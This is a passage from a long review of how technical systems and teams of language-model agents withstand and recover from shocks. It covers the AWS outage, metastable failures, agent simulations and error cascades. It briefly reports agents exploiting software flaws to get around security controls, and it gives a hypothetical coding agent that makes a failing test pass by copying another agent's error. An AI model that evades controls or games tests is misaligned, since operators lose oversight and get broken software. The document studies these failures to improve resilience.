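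Redshift's automatic repair also left some clusters unusable. It tried to replace machines that could not refresh their credentials, but EC2 could not start the replacements, so the clusters remained stuck partway through the change. AWS's support site switched to another region, but one of its subsystems then returned invalid responses that locked customers out. The designers had prepared for that subsystem failing to respond, but not for it returning invalid responses.

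Whether AWS was robust therefore depends on the function and the shock. Virtual servers that were already running kept working throughout the outage, but launches of new ones failed. Customers with copies of their databases in other regions could still use those copies. The recovery rate also depended on what was measured, since DynamoDB was back in under three hours but the whole event lasted fourteen and a half. Most of the adaptivity came from engineers, who improvised a fix for the lease manager and switched off automation that was doing harm.

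In Surfing Complexity's *Quick thoughts on the recent AWS outage* (2025), the software engineer Lorin Hochstein argues that automation that handles known faults also makes a system more complex, which introduces new failures that are rarer but can be more severe. He recommends investing both in this automation, which he calls robustness, and in the ability to handle surprises, which he calls resilience. Resilience requires spare capacity, manual controls and engineers with the expertise to use them. One outage cannot establish that automation generally replaces common failures with severe ones, because the outages that automation prevents go unreported. But AWS's account does support his narrower point that automatic repairs made this outage worse.

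### Why the lease manager stayed down

*Metastable failures in distributed systems* (Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues, 2021) gives a general account of failures that outlast their causes. In a metastable failure, a temporary event overloads a system, and the system's own response keeps it overloaded after the event has passed. The system stays busy but does very little useful work. Bronson and colleagues describe such failures as outliers that past experience gives no reason to expect, and that are much easier to explain afterwards than to predict.

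A common form is the retry storm. *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues, 2026) simulates a server that can answer 35 requests per time step. Clients send 30 per step, and a program resends any request unanswered for about four steps. The server recovered from a mild surge in requests, but after a stronger one the backlog kept growing even when clients had returned to sending 30.

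The threshold is a queue of about 140 requests, which is four steps' work for the server. If a surge leaves 100 requests in the queue, each waits about three steps, so the program resends nothing, and the spare capacity of 5 per step clears the queue in about 20 steps. If the surge leaves 200, each waits nearly six steps and the program resends it once. The server then receives about 60 messages a step, so the queue grows by about 25 a step.

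This example also shows how recovery rate and basin width can vary separately in software:

- If clients send 34 requests a step instead of 30, a queue of 100 takes 100 steps to clear instead of 20, but the threshold is still about 140.
- If the program resends after two steps instead of four, the threshold falls to about 70, but a queue of 50 still clears in 10 steps.

If an operator tested the second system with small batches of work, it would recover as fast as before, even though its basin had halved. A real parallel is a 2014 outage of Amazon's SimpleDB database, in which a short timeout helped start the overload and keep it going.

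Huang, Magnusson and colleagues (2022), in *Metastable Failures in the Wild*, cite that outage and derive a level of load at which a system will always recover once the cause has gone:

stable load = normal capacity / (w_L × w_C),

where w_L is the largest factor by which the failure can multiply the work and w_C is the largest factor by which it can divide the capacity. If a program resends each request at most twice, w_L is 3. With no loss of capacity, the server in the example is sure to recover only if clients send fewer than about 12 requests a step. With no limit on resending, no load is safe.

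Operators usually run above the stable load because it is cheaper. Huang and colleagues give the example of a database that handles 300 requests a second. If they add a cache, a fast store of recent answers, and it deals with 90% of requests, the system can serve 3,000 a second. But if the cache empties, all 3,000 requests reach the database, which can become too overloaded to refill the cache. In this worst case w_C is 10 and the stable load is still 300. The extra performance brings a risk of collapse, as Gentoo's reliance on Alice did.

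The length of the shock matters as well as its size, because the amplification takes time to build. At AWS, leases kept expiring for more than two and a half hours while DynamoDB was unreachable. A shorter interruption would probably have left fewer leases to renew, perhaps few enough for the lease manager to handle.

To find out how common metastable failures are, Huang and colleagues read hundreds of public incident reports. They identified 21 such failures and described one more from inside Twitter. At least 4 of the 15 major AWS outages in the preceding decade were metastable. Retries sustained more than half of the failures studied, and outages of 4 to 10 hours were the most common. The reports were often vague, so classifying them required judgement, and severe incidents are more likely to have a public report. But the AWS figure is a share of all the major AWS outages in that decade,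 so it is good evidence that metastability is a recurring cause of the worst outages.

### Was this a metastable failure?

AWS does not use the term "metastable" in its summary. Aleksey Charapko, who co-wrote the 2021 and 2022 papers, said in Payette (2025), *A UNH Expert Weighs In on the Amazon Web Services Outage*, that he would "not be surprised" if the outage was at least partly metastable. He compared such failures to a cereal box, which a small jolt can knock over but takes much more effort to stand up again.

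The lease manager's overload fits the definition closely. DynamoDB's failure triggered it, and renewal attempts sustained it for about three hours after that failure ended. The empty address record doesn't fit. It persisted because the Enactors could not repair the records, not because of overload. The health checks are harder to classify. The problem there was self-reinforcing, but engineers switched off the failover before the network delays ended, so nobody knows whether it would have outlasted its cause.

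Farahbakhsh and colleagues would count a wider set of failures as metastable. They trace these failures to parts that each act to stabilise themselves but destabilise one another. One of their cases, from a large gaming platform, appeared as swings in the number of active servers rather than a lasting overload. A monitor that checks only for high load or slow responses could miss such a failure.

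A metastable system shows the same hysteresis as a murky lake. In the retry example, the server can handle 30 requests per step before the surge but not after it, because slow answers lead to more requests. Similarly, a murky lake releases more phosphorus from its sediment.

A lake loses resilience over years as phosphorus builds up in its sediment, while a fleet can become vulnerable the moment someone shortens a timeout. Engineers can also restore a fleet's resilience faster, because deleting a queue takes minutes and removing a lake's sediment takes much longer.

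### Shedding load and restarting slowly

The usual fix is load shedding, refusing or dropping work until the system can catch up. Engineers must cut the load well below the level the system previously handled. They used load shedding in more than half of the incidents that Huang and colleagues studied, though this figure is partly circular, because the team treated load shedding as one of the signs of a metastable failure. Without a model of the feedback, engineers can't easily tell how much to shed, which prolongs outages and leads to drastic steps such as rebooting servers.

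A slow restart prevents a second collapse because, as Charapko explains, pent-up demand overwhelms a provider that switches everything on at once. AWS took almost two and a half hours to lift its limits on EC2 requests, so customers still got errors when the underlying systems were working again. AWS also throttled background jobs on Lambda, its service for running short programs, to protect requests that needed an immediate answer.

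Restarting the lease manager returned the system to its healthy state without making another collapse less likely, much like treating a lake by binding its phosphate. Changing the system's rules can reduce that risk. AWS says it will limit incoming work to its network-update system based on queue length, and cap how much capacity a load balancer can remove during failovers. It is also building tests of the lease manager's recovery.

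Farahbakhsh and colleagues argue that load shedding often treats the symptom rather than the cause. In their simulation, making the program wait longer before each successive retry prevented the collapse. Having the server answer original requests before retries worked even better, because it avoided the extra delay. Both remedies keep the full workload, but someone must first find the harmful loop, or at least prove that the system will settle after any shock of a given kind.

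Tools for finding such weaknesses existed before the outage. *Analyzing Metastable Failures*, a May 2025 paper by Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, combines queueing theory, simulations and emulated services to predict when a service is vulnerable. Amazon's research site hosts the paper, and Charapko understands that AWS has a team dedicated to the subject, but the lease manager still collapsed. Predictions cover only the parts and conditions that engineers have modelled, and engineers can easily leave out a recovery that involves the whole fleet at once.

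### Agents as first responders

In October 2025, people had to work out what the automation was doing before they could repair it. In *On-Call Is Now Theatre* (2026), the software engineer Boris Tane argues that AI agents should now do most of this work. Companies set their alarms to go off rarely because waking an engineer is expensive. Agents could examine thousands of weak signals, investigate several explanations in parallel and fix what they can. They would call a person only for a genuinely new problem, with the evidence already assembled. Tane has a commercial interest in this idea because he is building a company on it.

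Hochstein (2026) replied a day later in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*. He expects agents to handle many incidents successfully, but doubts that they will always call for help when they should. He fears that agents with permission to change a live system will misjudge a complex fault and make it worse with their repairs. People would join late and have to understand both the original fault and what the agents had done, perhaps while the agents were still making changes. He thinks better models may be harder to predict, because they pursue goals in ways that a human colleague would not. As an example, he cites two incidents at OpenAI and Hugging Face in which agents exploited unknown software flaws to get around security controls.

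Much of the disagreement concerns what agents may do without approval. Anthropic's *Claude on call* describes an agent that responds first when the company's systems for building and testing software fail. The agent posts its first analysis a median of 14 minutes after an incident opens. Its fixes are most often code changes that a person reviews and merges, though a separate agent can automatically widen or reverse the release of new features. The article promotes Anthropic's own product and does not report how often the analyses were right or an agent made matters worse. The article supports Tane's claim that agents can investigate quickly, but it doesn't test Hochstein's scenario, which requires agents that freely change a failing system.

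The AWS outage makes that scenario plausible, since much simpler automation removed healthy capacity and left Redshift clusters unusable. Engineers switched off the harmful failovers, and as a precaution, operators could keep a similar control over agents. But switching agents off doesn't undo changes they have already made, and someone must first recognise that the agents are the problem.

Several agents might catch one another's mistakes. Surfing Complexity's *Lots of AI SRE, no AI incident management* argues that a single responder, human or AI, can fixate on one explanation, so difficult incidents need people or agents with different perspectives. Those perspectives give the repair team response diversity. The post also argues that someone needs to keep track of who is investigating what.

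A search of news reports found no well-documented outage in 2026 caused by interacting language-model agents, but one search can't rule out such a case, especially as companies don't have to publish the cause of an outage. AI did play an indirect part in some of the outages that hit banks and the US National Security Agency in November. *A failure of implementation* (Forlini, 2026) attributes failures to hurried patches for security flaws that AI had found. A congressional official quoted in *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI* (Tangermann, 2026) said that organisations were applying more patches at once than their systems were designed for. *Why the internet suddenly broke all at once* (Walker, 2026) reports that the month's outages were probably unconnected. If the official is right, repair work caused the overload, as it did in the lease manager, but people had chosen to do all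 the repairs at once.

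## Language-model agents sharing scarce resources: collapse and recovery

Researchers have no well-documented outage to study, so they have built small simulated worlds to find out how groups of language-model agents collapse. In most of these worlds, the agents share a resource that can run out, so each agent's choices affect all the others. Researchers can run a simulation many times and count how many runs survive and how many fail, which is much harder to do with a real ecosystem such as a lake.

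### A town with three factories

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Human Values Matter*, applied the valley picture directly to agents. Their simulated town, CIVA, normally starts with 25 residents, each controlled by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. Each day, residents observe their surroundings, exchange messages, choose what to do and write a short memory, which they keep for three days.

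Residents earn resources by working in one of three factories, which divide their output equally among their workers. Each resident starts with seven to nine units, needs about one a day, and dies when it cannot meet this need. At full efficiency the factories together produce 25 units a day, just enough for 25 residents, but a factory with few workers runs well below that level. Residents can also give resources away, spend them to create a new resident, propose merging two factories, or attack another resident. A successful attack kills the victim and transfers its resources to the attacker.

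The researchers changed the residents' values through their prompts, using the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's list of ten basic human values. To remove benevolence, for example, they told residents to be indifferent to others' needs and pursue their own advantage. Residents "without benevolence" were therefore instructed to reject it, rather than simply given prompts that didn't mention it. When every resident rejected benevolence, the population quickly collapsed.

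To estimate the basin's width, the team started towns with 3, 6, 12, 18, 27 or 33 residents and gave each resident a 50% chance of receiving the altered value. They fitted a curve to the average daily change in population at each population size. The curve crosses zero at two population levels, a stable one (the valley floor) and an unstable one (the crest), and the gap between them is the basin width.

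The team also measured the day-to-day autocorrelation of the population in towns that did not collapse. If autocorrelation equals exp(−λΔt), as in the simple model of slowing down, each value implies a return time of 1/λ.

| Value that about half the residents rejected | Basin width, in residents | Autocorrelation | Implied return time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.0 | 0.985 | 66 days |
| Benevolence | 5.4 | 0.993 | 142 days |
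| Power | 11.2 | 0.989 | 90 days |
| Tradition | 21.4 | 0.958 | 23 days |

An unaltered town could fall almost 19 residents below its stable population and still, on average, recover. When about half the residents rejected benevolence, losing six was enough to make further decline more likely than recovery. Rejecting power also reduced the losses a town could recover from, although towns also did badly when all residents valued power. In one log, residents who rejected power enforced equality so strictly that they had little reason to expand the town, and it kept shrinking.

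Recovery was slower where the basin was narrower, as theory predicts near a saddle-node bifurcation. This is some evidence that groups of language-model agents can recover more slowly near a collapse. But two rankings of four conditions would match by chance one time in 24, and the changes in recovery rate and basin width differed in size. Rejecting tradition made recovery nearly three times as fast but widened the basin by only 13%. Recovery rates alone could have been used to rank these towns by basin width, but not to estimate the widths.

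The implied return times are also doubtful, because the simulations lasted only 50 or 100 days. Many towns started far from their stable level, so the autocorrelation probably reflects their long climb or fall towards it as well as their recovery from small disturbances. Zhang and colleagues compared towns with different instructions, but did not test whether autocorrelation rose within a town before it collapsed, the test that hive temperature failed. To use the signal, a monitor would have to distinguish an autocorrelation of 0.985 from one of 0.993 in a single short record.

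The basin widths have a different weakness because they reduce a town's state to its headcount. A town that starts with 12 residents has fresh supplies and no history of violence. One that has fallen from 25 to 12 may have poor residents who have just attacked one another, so it may be less likely to recover. An operator could avoid this problem by measuring basin width on copies of a fleet in a test environment, removing different numbers of agents partway through a run and recording which copies recover.

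### Jumps at intermediate shares

The team also varied the share of residents with an altered value from 0% to 100% in steps of 25 percentage points, in runs that started with 15 residents. They measured the average population over the whole run as a fraction of the starting population. Like the area-lost score, this measure reflects both how deep a decline is and how long it lasts. The average often changed abruptly from one share to the next. According to the main text, the jump occurs at about 25% for rejecting benevolence and 75% for valuing power, but according to an appendix, the jump for benevolence is nearer 50%.

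These jumps are weak evidence of a threshold. Each share had only three runs, so one extra collapse could lower the average by up to a third. Residents also received their values at random, so in a town of 15 with a nominal share of 25%, the actual share would typically differ from 25% by about 11 percentage points. A steep but smooth decline could therefore look like a jump. More runs at closely spaced shares would help distinguish the two, especially if researchers reported the fraction of towns that collapsed.

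The general pattern also appeared with a second model, Mistral Medium 3, and the harm from rejecting benevolence also appeared in towns of 100. However, Zhang and colleagues warn that the thresholds depend on the model. An operator who replaced a fleet's model would have to measure them again.

### One score for withstanding and recovering

CIVA estimates basin width and recovery rate separately, but its residents face no deliberate shock. Chacon-Chamorro, Giraldo and colleagues (2024) designed a score for groups that face such shocks in *Cooperative Resilience in Artificial Intelligence Multiagent Systems*. They define cooperative resilience as a group's ability to anticipate, prepare for, resist and recover from events that threaten its members' joint welfare, and to transform itself in response. The group may consist of people, machines or both.

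To calculate the score, they first choose measures of welfare, such as how much food remains and how equally members share it. They record each measure with and without a disruption. For one disruption and one measure, the score is

(t + F·Δ₁ + G·Δ₂) / (t + Δ₁ + Δ₂).

Here t is the time before the disruption, Δ₁ is the time from the disruption to the lowest point, and Δ₂ is the time from there to the end of the recovery period. F is total performance during the decline divided by what it would have been without the disruption, and G is the same ratio for the recovery period. A score of 1 means the disruption made no difference.

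Although the formula has separate terms for decline and recovery, it does not keep the two abilities apart. If normal performance is constant, the terms add up to

1 − (output lost) / (normal output over the whole period).

This is the area-lost score on a different scale. Fleets A and B, which each lost 100 tasks in opposite ways, would both score 0.975 if the shock came at hour 20 and the period ended at hour 40. If the same shock came at hour 180 and the period ended at hour 200, both would score 0.995, only because they had worked normally for longer before it.

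For repeated disruptions, the method averages two successive scores and multiplies the result by one plus the change between them. Scores of 0.6 and then 0.8 give 0.84, while 0.8 and then 0.6 give 0.56. The adjustment is meant to capture transformation, but a group can also score higher the second time because there was less left for the second shock to destroy. Finally, the method combines the welfare measures with a harmonic mean, which low values pull down strongly. Three perfect scores and one of 0.25 give 0.57, whereas an ordinary average would give 0.81.

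The researchers tested the resilience score in a game where agents pick apples that regrow faster when more are left on the tree. If an agent takes the last apple, the tree disappears for good. Agents based on GPT-4 generally scored lower than agents trained on the game when apples suddenly vanished, but higher when greedy bots joined for a while. After the bots left, the GPT-4 agents changed how fast they used up the apples, while the trained agents carried on as before.

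### People and GPT-4 in the same orchard

Chacon-Chamorro, Pinzón and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Cooperative Resilience in Multiagent Systems*, had groups of people and groups of GPT-4 agents play a version of this game. A greedy bot harvested throughout. One, two or three shocks removed each apple with a probability of 30%, 50% or 70%, but spared trees with only one apple left. Some groups could communicate, people by voice and GPT-4 agents by short text messages.

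The human groups scored higher overall than the GPT-4 groups, and their scores stayed high as the shocks became more frequent and severe. Communication raised the human scores only slightly. The GPT-4 groups' scores fell sharply as conditions worsened if the agents could not communicate. Communication improved their scores and helped them keep more apples and trees, but they still did badly when shocks were both frequent and severe. People and agents mostly used messages to share information and seldom proposed a joint plan or made an agreement.

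The gap probably came more from how the groups harvested throughout than from how they recovered after shocks. The GPT-4 agents tended to take the last apples, which made recovery impossible, and their groups used up everything before step 250. The researchers therefore ran a longer, 1,000-step test with people only. Apples grew back more slowly in this test, but these groups still kept about 60% of the trees.

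The scoring method makes this hard to settle. The 2024 study compared each type of agent with its own undisturbed performance. The 2025 study used one baseline for all four kinds of group to make their scores comparable, but this gives a low score to a group that always keeps few apples, even if shocks do not affect it. Suppose the baseline is 60 apples and a group has 30 with or without shocks. It would score 1 against its own record and about 0.5 against the shared baseline. The 2025 scores therefore mix a group's ordinary performance with its ability to withstand shocks and recover from them.

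All groups also played the scenarios in the same order, from mild to severe, so practice may have helped people cope with the hardest ones. The comparison is good evidence that GPT-4 agents managed this orchard worse than people did, but weak evidence about current models, which are several generations newer.

In *Learning Incentive Structures for Cooperative Resilience in Multi-Agent Systems under Social Dilemmas*, Chacon-Chamorro, Giraldo and Quijano (2026) later used the score to train agents, which were small networks rather than language models. Agents whose rewards combined their own harvest with a reward learned from high-scoring runs exhausted the apples less often.

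### A shrinking fishery

*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) tested whether newer models can reorganise when their situation becomes untenable. Five agents fish a lake for up to 12 rounds, and each needs seven units of fish a round. The fish left after each harvest double in number, up to the lake's capacity, so a full lake can supply half its capacity every round. A lake with a capacity of 100 can supply 50 units, well above the 35 the agents need. In the harshest version, capacity falls to 56, so the lake can supply only 28 units a round, enough for four agents.

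In some runs, agents could write rules as short programs and adopt them by majority vote. Rehm ran each version 40 times, using eight models that included Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Mistral Large 3. When fish were plentiful, rule-making raised the share of runs that lasted all 12 rounds without anyone starving from 52.5% to 75%, but this difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. In the harshest version, the share rose only from 0% to 2.5%.

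The agents often proposed a rule that could have prevented starvation by expelling a member. But when the preview of a proposed law named the member who would have to go, only 1.6% of such laws passed. The group had to adopt a new arrangement as well as devise it. The Gentoo research similarly distinguished the ability to change from the propensity to change.

Two changes each raised survival in the harshest version to 27.5%, or 11 of 40 runs. When the agents could reason at greater length, all 11 surviving groups reduced their membership. With a reserve of 100 units instead, ten of the 11 surviving groups kept all five members. The reserve helped groups withstand the shortage, while longer reasoning helped them reorganise. An operator who saw only the survival rate would miss this difference, which would matter in a longer shortage because the reserve would eventually run out. The experiment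 does not measure recovery, because the lake's capacity never returns.

The distribution of power may matter too. In a similar game, *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) reports that agents with equal power kept a shared pool of money near its maximum, while groups with unequal power exhausted it earlier and more often.

### A server that recovers before the agents do

*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) describes an experiment on recovery. Sixteen agents each have one job to complete within four rounds, using either of two servers. Server A can process six jobs a round but is down for the first two rounds. Server B can process two jobs a round throughout. The status report is two rounds out of date, so it still lists A as unavailable after A has recovered.

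Agents often failed to try server A again. In one version of the test, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna missed 60.9% of deadlines. Adding a 69-word explanation that A could recover cut this to 6.8%, while a reminder of the existing rules of about the same length cut it only to 51.6%. The server's recovery therefore did not restore the group's output until the agents had a reason to try it again.

Sharing the news that server A was working created another problem. In the last round of a controlled test, nine jobs remained and the two servers could complete eight between them. Four of the five models tested, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, sent nearly every job to A, which completed six while B stood idle. The fifth, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, sent too many jobs to B.

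The agents had identical instructions and information and could not see one another's choices. If each chooses A independently with the same probability, the group can complete at most 7.4 jobs on average, which happens when that probability is about 74%. To do better, the agents need some way to make different choices. The researchers gave them random numbers without saying what the numbers were for. GPT-6.1 Sol completed 6 jobs on average with no number, 7.25 when each agent had a different number, and 5.12 when all nine had the same one. Different numbers also helped Gemini, but Claude Haiku 5.5 still sent everything to A.

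This is response diversity among copies of a single model, produced by varying their inputs. GPT-6.1 Sol sent almost the same share of jobs to A whether the numbers within a group were the same (160 of 216) or different (158 of 216). An operator who tracked only the average load on each server would therefore have missed the difference between the two conditions. To detect it, they would need to record how often agents make the same choice at the same time.

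Sending everything to A did no harm when the agents had one more round or when A could handle all the remaining jobs. The harm from crowding depends on how demand compares with the capacity available before the deadline, as it did for the lease manager at AWS.

### One agent for each user, or one for everyone

A single agent that assigns all the work could avoid such crowding. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) compared teams of agents that each serve one user against a single coordinator that serves every user. They tested up to five models in 77 scenarios where users shared a computing budget, a queue for merging code, a clinic's calendar, or a group order or booking. They applied no sudden shock, so the results mainly measure performance under a constant shortage, not the ability to withstand a shock or recover from one.

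Teams generally did worse than the coordinator, even when their agents could exchange messages. With the shared computing budget, teams using Claude Opus 5 achieved 30% of the best possible result, compared with 64% for the coordinator. Larger teams had more agents that never acted. The share of GPT-5.6 Sol agents that ever acted fell from 82% in teams of four to 25% in teams of sixteen. Counting the agents in a fleet may therefore greatly overstate how many could help in a crisis.

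The clinic comes closest to a test of reorganisation. Its calendar is full, so an agent must move a routine appointment to fit in an urgent patient, then rebook the patient it displaced. When the facts about a patient arrived over several calls, Opus 5 teams succeeded in 70% of cases and the coordinator in 85%. For 80% of the urgent patients these teams failed, at least one agent had all the relevant facts by the end, so lack of information was usually not the reason. Clearer instructions on booking urgent patients and acting on information from other callers raised the teams' success across all the clinic scenarios from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the coordinator's 84.3%.

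Other remedies worked only in some settings. Adding a lead agent helped teams share the computing budget, but for group orders and bookings, letting only a lead check out did no better than rerunning the failed cases. Blocking checkout until the agent had read its messages raised the share of previously failed Opus 5 cases that honoured the user's request to 73%, compared with 46% on a plain rerun.

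These results favour central coordination when everything works, but Paliskara and colleagues did not test what happens when the coordinator fails or makes a serious mistake. Gentoo's bug reports also moved fastest when they all went through Alice. To compare resilience fairly, researchers would need to disable the coordinator in one test and one member of a team in another, both partway through a task, then measure the immediate loss and how well the remaining agents took over.

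## Agent teams with faulty members: errors that spread and teams that repair themselves

An agent that stops working costs its team only its own output. An agent that keeps working but passes on a wrong result can cost much more, because others may build on that result and pass it on in turn. Suppose that k agents read each faulty output and that each of them independently passes the fault on with probability p. One faulty output then leads to m = kp new ones on average, those lead to m² more, and so on. As long as m is below 1, the expected size of the whole cascade, counting the original fault, is

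1 + m + m² + … = 1/(1 − m).

With four readers for each output, the results are:

| Chance of passing the fault on, p | m | Expected cascade size |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.40 | 1.7 |
| 0.20 | 0.80 | 5 |
| 0.24 | 0.96 | 25 |
| 0.25 | 1.00 | No limit |

Raising p from 0.20 to 0.24 makes the expected cascade five times as large. At 0.25 the sum no longer converges, and only the size of the fleet limits the cascade.

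Recovery also slows near this threshold. The expected number of new faults is multiplied by m at each step, so it takes about 3 steps to halve when m is 0.80 and about 17 when m is 0.96. If m rose gradually, an operator could in principle detect the approaching threshold by planting small, harmless faults and tracing them. But m can also jump, for example from 0.8 to 1 when p is 0.20 and every output gets a fifth reader.

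### Faults that spread through shared files

*A Threshold Model of Fault Propagation in AI-Native Software Ecosystems* (Russo, 2026) applied this arithmetic to coding agents that submit their work as pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project's code. Russo links two pull requests if they are open at the same time and modify the same file, and assumes that a fault crosses each link with probability q.

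An error could spread from one agent's work to another's. In a hypothetical billing program, one agent rewrites a function so that it wrongly leaves out the last day of each billing period. Another agent, working on the same file, finds that its own test now fails, and makes the test pass by leaving out the last day too. Undoing the original change no longer repairs the program, because the error now exists in two places. This is a form of hysteresis. By contrast, when many changes fail their tests only because a shared module is broken, repairing the module fixes them all.

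In a real project, some changes have far more links than others, and a fault that travels along links tends to arrive at the well-connected ones. The number that matters is therefore κ, the average number of further links at a change that a fault has just reached. If ⟨k⟩ is the average number of links per change and ⟨k²⟩ the average of its square,

κ = (⟨k²⟩ − ⟨k⟩) / ⟨k⟩,

and spread sustains itself when q is above 1/κ. If every change has two links, κ is 1 and no value of q below 100% is enough. If one change in ten has nine links and the rest have one each, the average is lower, at 1.8, but κ is 4. In a large, randomly connected network with that mix, a fault needs to cross only a quarter of the links it meets.

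Russo computed these thresholds for 33,105 agent-written changes in 2,731 public projects. Most projects had no overlapping changes. Among the 472 with a defined threshold, the median was 56%, which is reassuringly high. But 13 busy projects, which contained 42.5% of all the changes, had thresholds below 5%. One company's coding agent wrote 95.9% of the changes in those 13 projects, so the result largely reflects how people use a single product.

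The average cascade size does not reliably show how close such a network is to its threshold. Across the collection, a change had 2.6 links on average, but κ was about 108, which puts the threshold at 0.93%. By Russo's formula, a random network with these figures and a q of 0.9% would have an average cascade of only 1.7 changes. Most faults would start in changes with few or no links and would not spread, so the average would obscure the rare fault that reached a hub.

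Nobody has yet measured q. In a pilot, Russo tried to replay 20 pairs of changes with a planted fault, but none met the conditions for a valid trial. The network also combines seven months of events without recording their order. One change accumulated 731 links, although no project ever had more than 139 changes open at once. The low thresholds therefore show where faults have many opportunities to spread, but they are not evidence that faults have spread there.

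Even a sharp rise in failures in one of these projects would not confirm the threshold model, because failures would also rise if agents submitted changes faster than people could review them. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers could compare projects with similar review capacity but different patterns of shared files. Only the threshold model predicts that failures in these projects would begin to rise sharply at different levels of activity.

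### Errors that agents do not drop

Faults can also spread through messages. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, modelled a single false claim in a team that works in rounds. In each round, an agent that reads the claim from a colleague adopts it with probability β, and an agent that holds the claim drops it with probability δ. The claim grows from a small start if

β·ρ(A) > δ,

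where ρ(A), the spectral radius, measures how strongly the network of messages can amplify a signal. If every agent reads k others, ρ(A) is simply k.

The condition is close to the cascade arithmetic. An agent holds the claim for about 1/δ rounds and persuades about kβ/δ others in that time, and this number takes the place of m. Suppose four agents read each message and each has a 5% chance of adopting the claim. Then m is 0.2 if an agent repeats the claim for one round, but 2 if it repeats it for ten rounds, which is enough for the claim to spread.

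In the four team layouts that Xie and colleagues fitted, δ was between 0 and 0.025, so agents hardly ever dropped the claim after adopting it. The criterion never predicts growth in a one-way chain, where no message returns to an earlier agent, because ρ(A) is zero. However, an error can still pass from the first agent in the chain to the last.

The researchers tested how far an error would spread in six widely used frameworks for building agent teams. They planted an outdated notice about a change of data source in the instructions of each team's entry agent. In five of the frameworks, every agent ended up relying on the notice, even in some teams that included a reviewer. This probably overstates the danger of an ordinary mistake, because agents tend to trust their instructions. When the researchers instead introduced a plain false claim through ordinary channels in LangGraph, one of the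 six frameworks, it corrupted the final product in at most 12% of runs.

The LangGraph and CrewAI frameworks arrange agents in a star, with a supervisor that exchanges messages with every worker. In both, an error that started with the supervisor reached 100% of the team. The supervisor filtered out most errors that started with a worker, which had an infection rate of only 9.7% in LangGraph and 15.9% in CrewAI. The comparison of coordinators and teams by Paliskara and colleagues did not test the risk of a supervisor spreading its own errors.

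Xie and colleagues also argue that errors become harder to correct with time. Teams produced 1.0 rounds of faulty work when the correction came at step 2, and 3.9 rounds when it came at step 6. But this measure includes the faulty work done before the correction, so it would rise with delay even if later errors were no harder to correct.

As a remedy, the researchers added a program that splits each message into separate claims and compares them with claims it has already confirmed. It returns contradictory claims to the sender and can check uncertain ones against outside evidence. The program lowers β and raises δ without changing which agents talk to each other, and it kept the error out of the final result in at least 89% of runs.

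### Why similar agents fail together

The cascade arithmetic treats every reader as equally likely to fail. *Systemic Risk in a Unifying Framework for Cascading Processes on Networks* (Lorenz, Battiston and Schweitzer, 2009) instead gives each member of a network its own breaking point. A member fails when its fragility reaches that point, and its failure makes its neighbours more fragile. The final damage depends on the average and the spread of the members' initial distance from failure, and in some versions of the model a small change in these conditions leads to a global collapse.

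In one version, a member's fragility is the share of its neighbours that have failed, and the member fails when that share reaches its breaking point. If ten agents all read one another and each has a breaking point of 45%, the team withstands four failures, but a fifth brings down everyone else. The team can be weaker when breaking points vary, even if their average stays the same. If one agent fails and the other nine have breaking points spread evenly from 5% to 85%, they all fail one after another, starting with the lowest. If the agent that breaks at 15% broke at 60% instead, the cascade would stop after two failures.

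Identical agents thus withstand small shocks but not larger ones, while how a mixed team fares depends on exactly how its members differ. Identical agents can also fail together without errors spreading between them, because an input that misleads one copy will mislead the others too.

Using models from different companies adds less variety than one might expect. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of hundreds of models to multiple-choice questions. In one set of 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. In another set of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when they had different makers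 and designs, which suggests that variety may shrink as models improve.

Forecasting studies express the loss as a number of independent forecasters. If n forecasters have errors with a correlation r, their average is as reliable as that of

n / (1 + (n − 1)·r)

independent ones, which follows from the formula for the variation of grassland plots. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.68 between agents running the same model, so ten of them were worth about 1.4. As a group they were right 67.6% of the time, no better than a single agent at 70.2%. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. By the same formula, those three models together are worth about 1.2 independent forecasters.

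Some of these correlations arise without shared flaws. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) notes that two unrelated models will agree more than chance predicts if both get easy questions right and hard ones wrong. Likewise, a surprising event makes every sensible forecaster err in the same direction. The distinction matters less to a fleet's operator than to someone trying to build more varied models, because the operator's agents fail together on a hard input either way.

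Shared errors also weaken supervision. When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade others, the grader overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it would have made the same mistake. The effect was strongest for models from the same company or family. An agent that reviews the work of its own copies may therefore miss errors they all make.

### Withstanding random errors

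Extra agents help most when their errors are independent, and this is the case that Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ResMAS*, tested. Their agents answer a question over three rounds, reading the previous answers of the agents they are linked to, and then take a majority vote. In each round, every agent has a probability p of giving a random answer. If F(p) is the team's accuracy at that error rate, its resilience is

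R = (1/F(0)) × ∫₀¹ F(p) dp,

the average accuracy across all error rates as a fraction of undisturbed accuracy.

The researchers built 30 random networks and tested them on predicting legal chess moves. Resilience generally rose with the number of agents and links, but later tests included exceptions. On hard mathematics problems, their best ten-agent designs scored 0.81 with either 10 or 30 links. On the chess task, a design with 15 agents and 30 links scored 0.78, while one with 10 agents and 10 links scored 0.80. Rewriting the agents' instructions also helped, for example by warning them that their neighbours' answers might mislead them.

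The kind of error probably explains why extra links can help even though, in the cascade arithmetic, extra readers make a cascade larger. Random answers rarely agree, and a reader has little reason to adopt them, so a link is more likely to spread a correction than a mistake. The notice that Xie and colleagues planted was plausible and the same for everyone, so links spread it. An operator who added links after a test with random errors could make the fleet more vulnerable to a convincing error.

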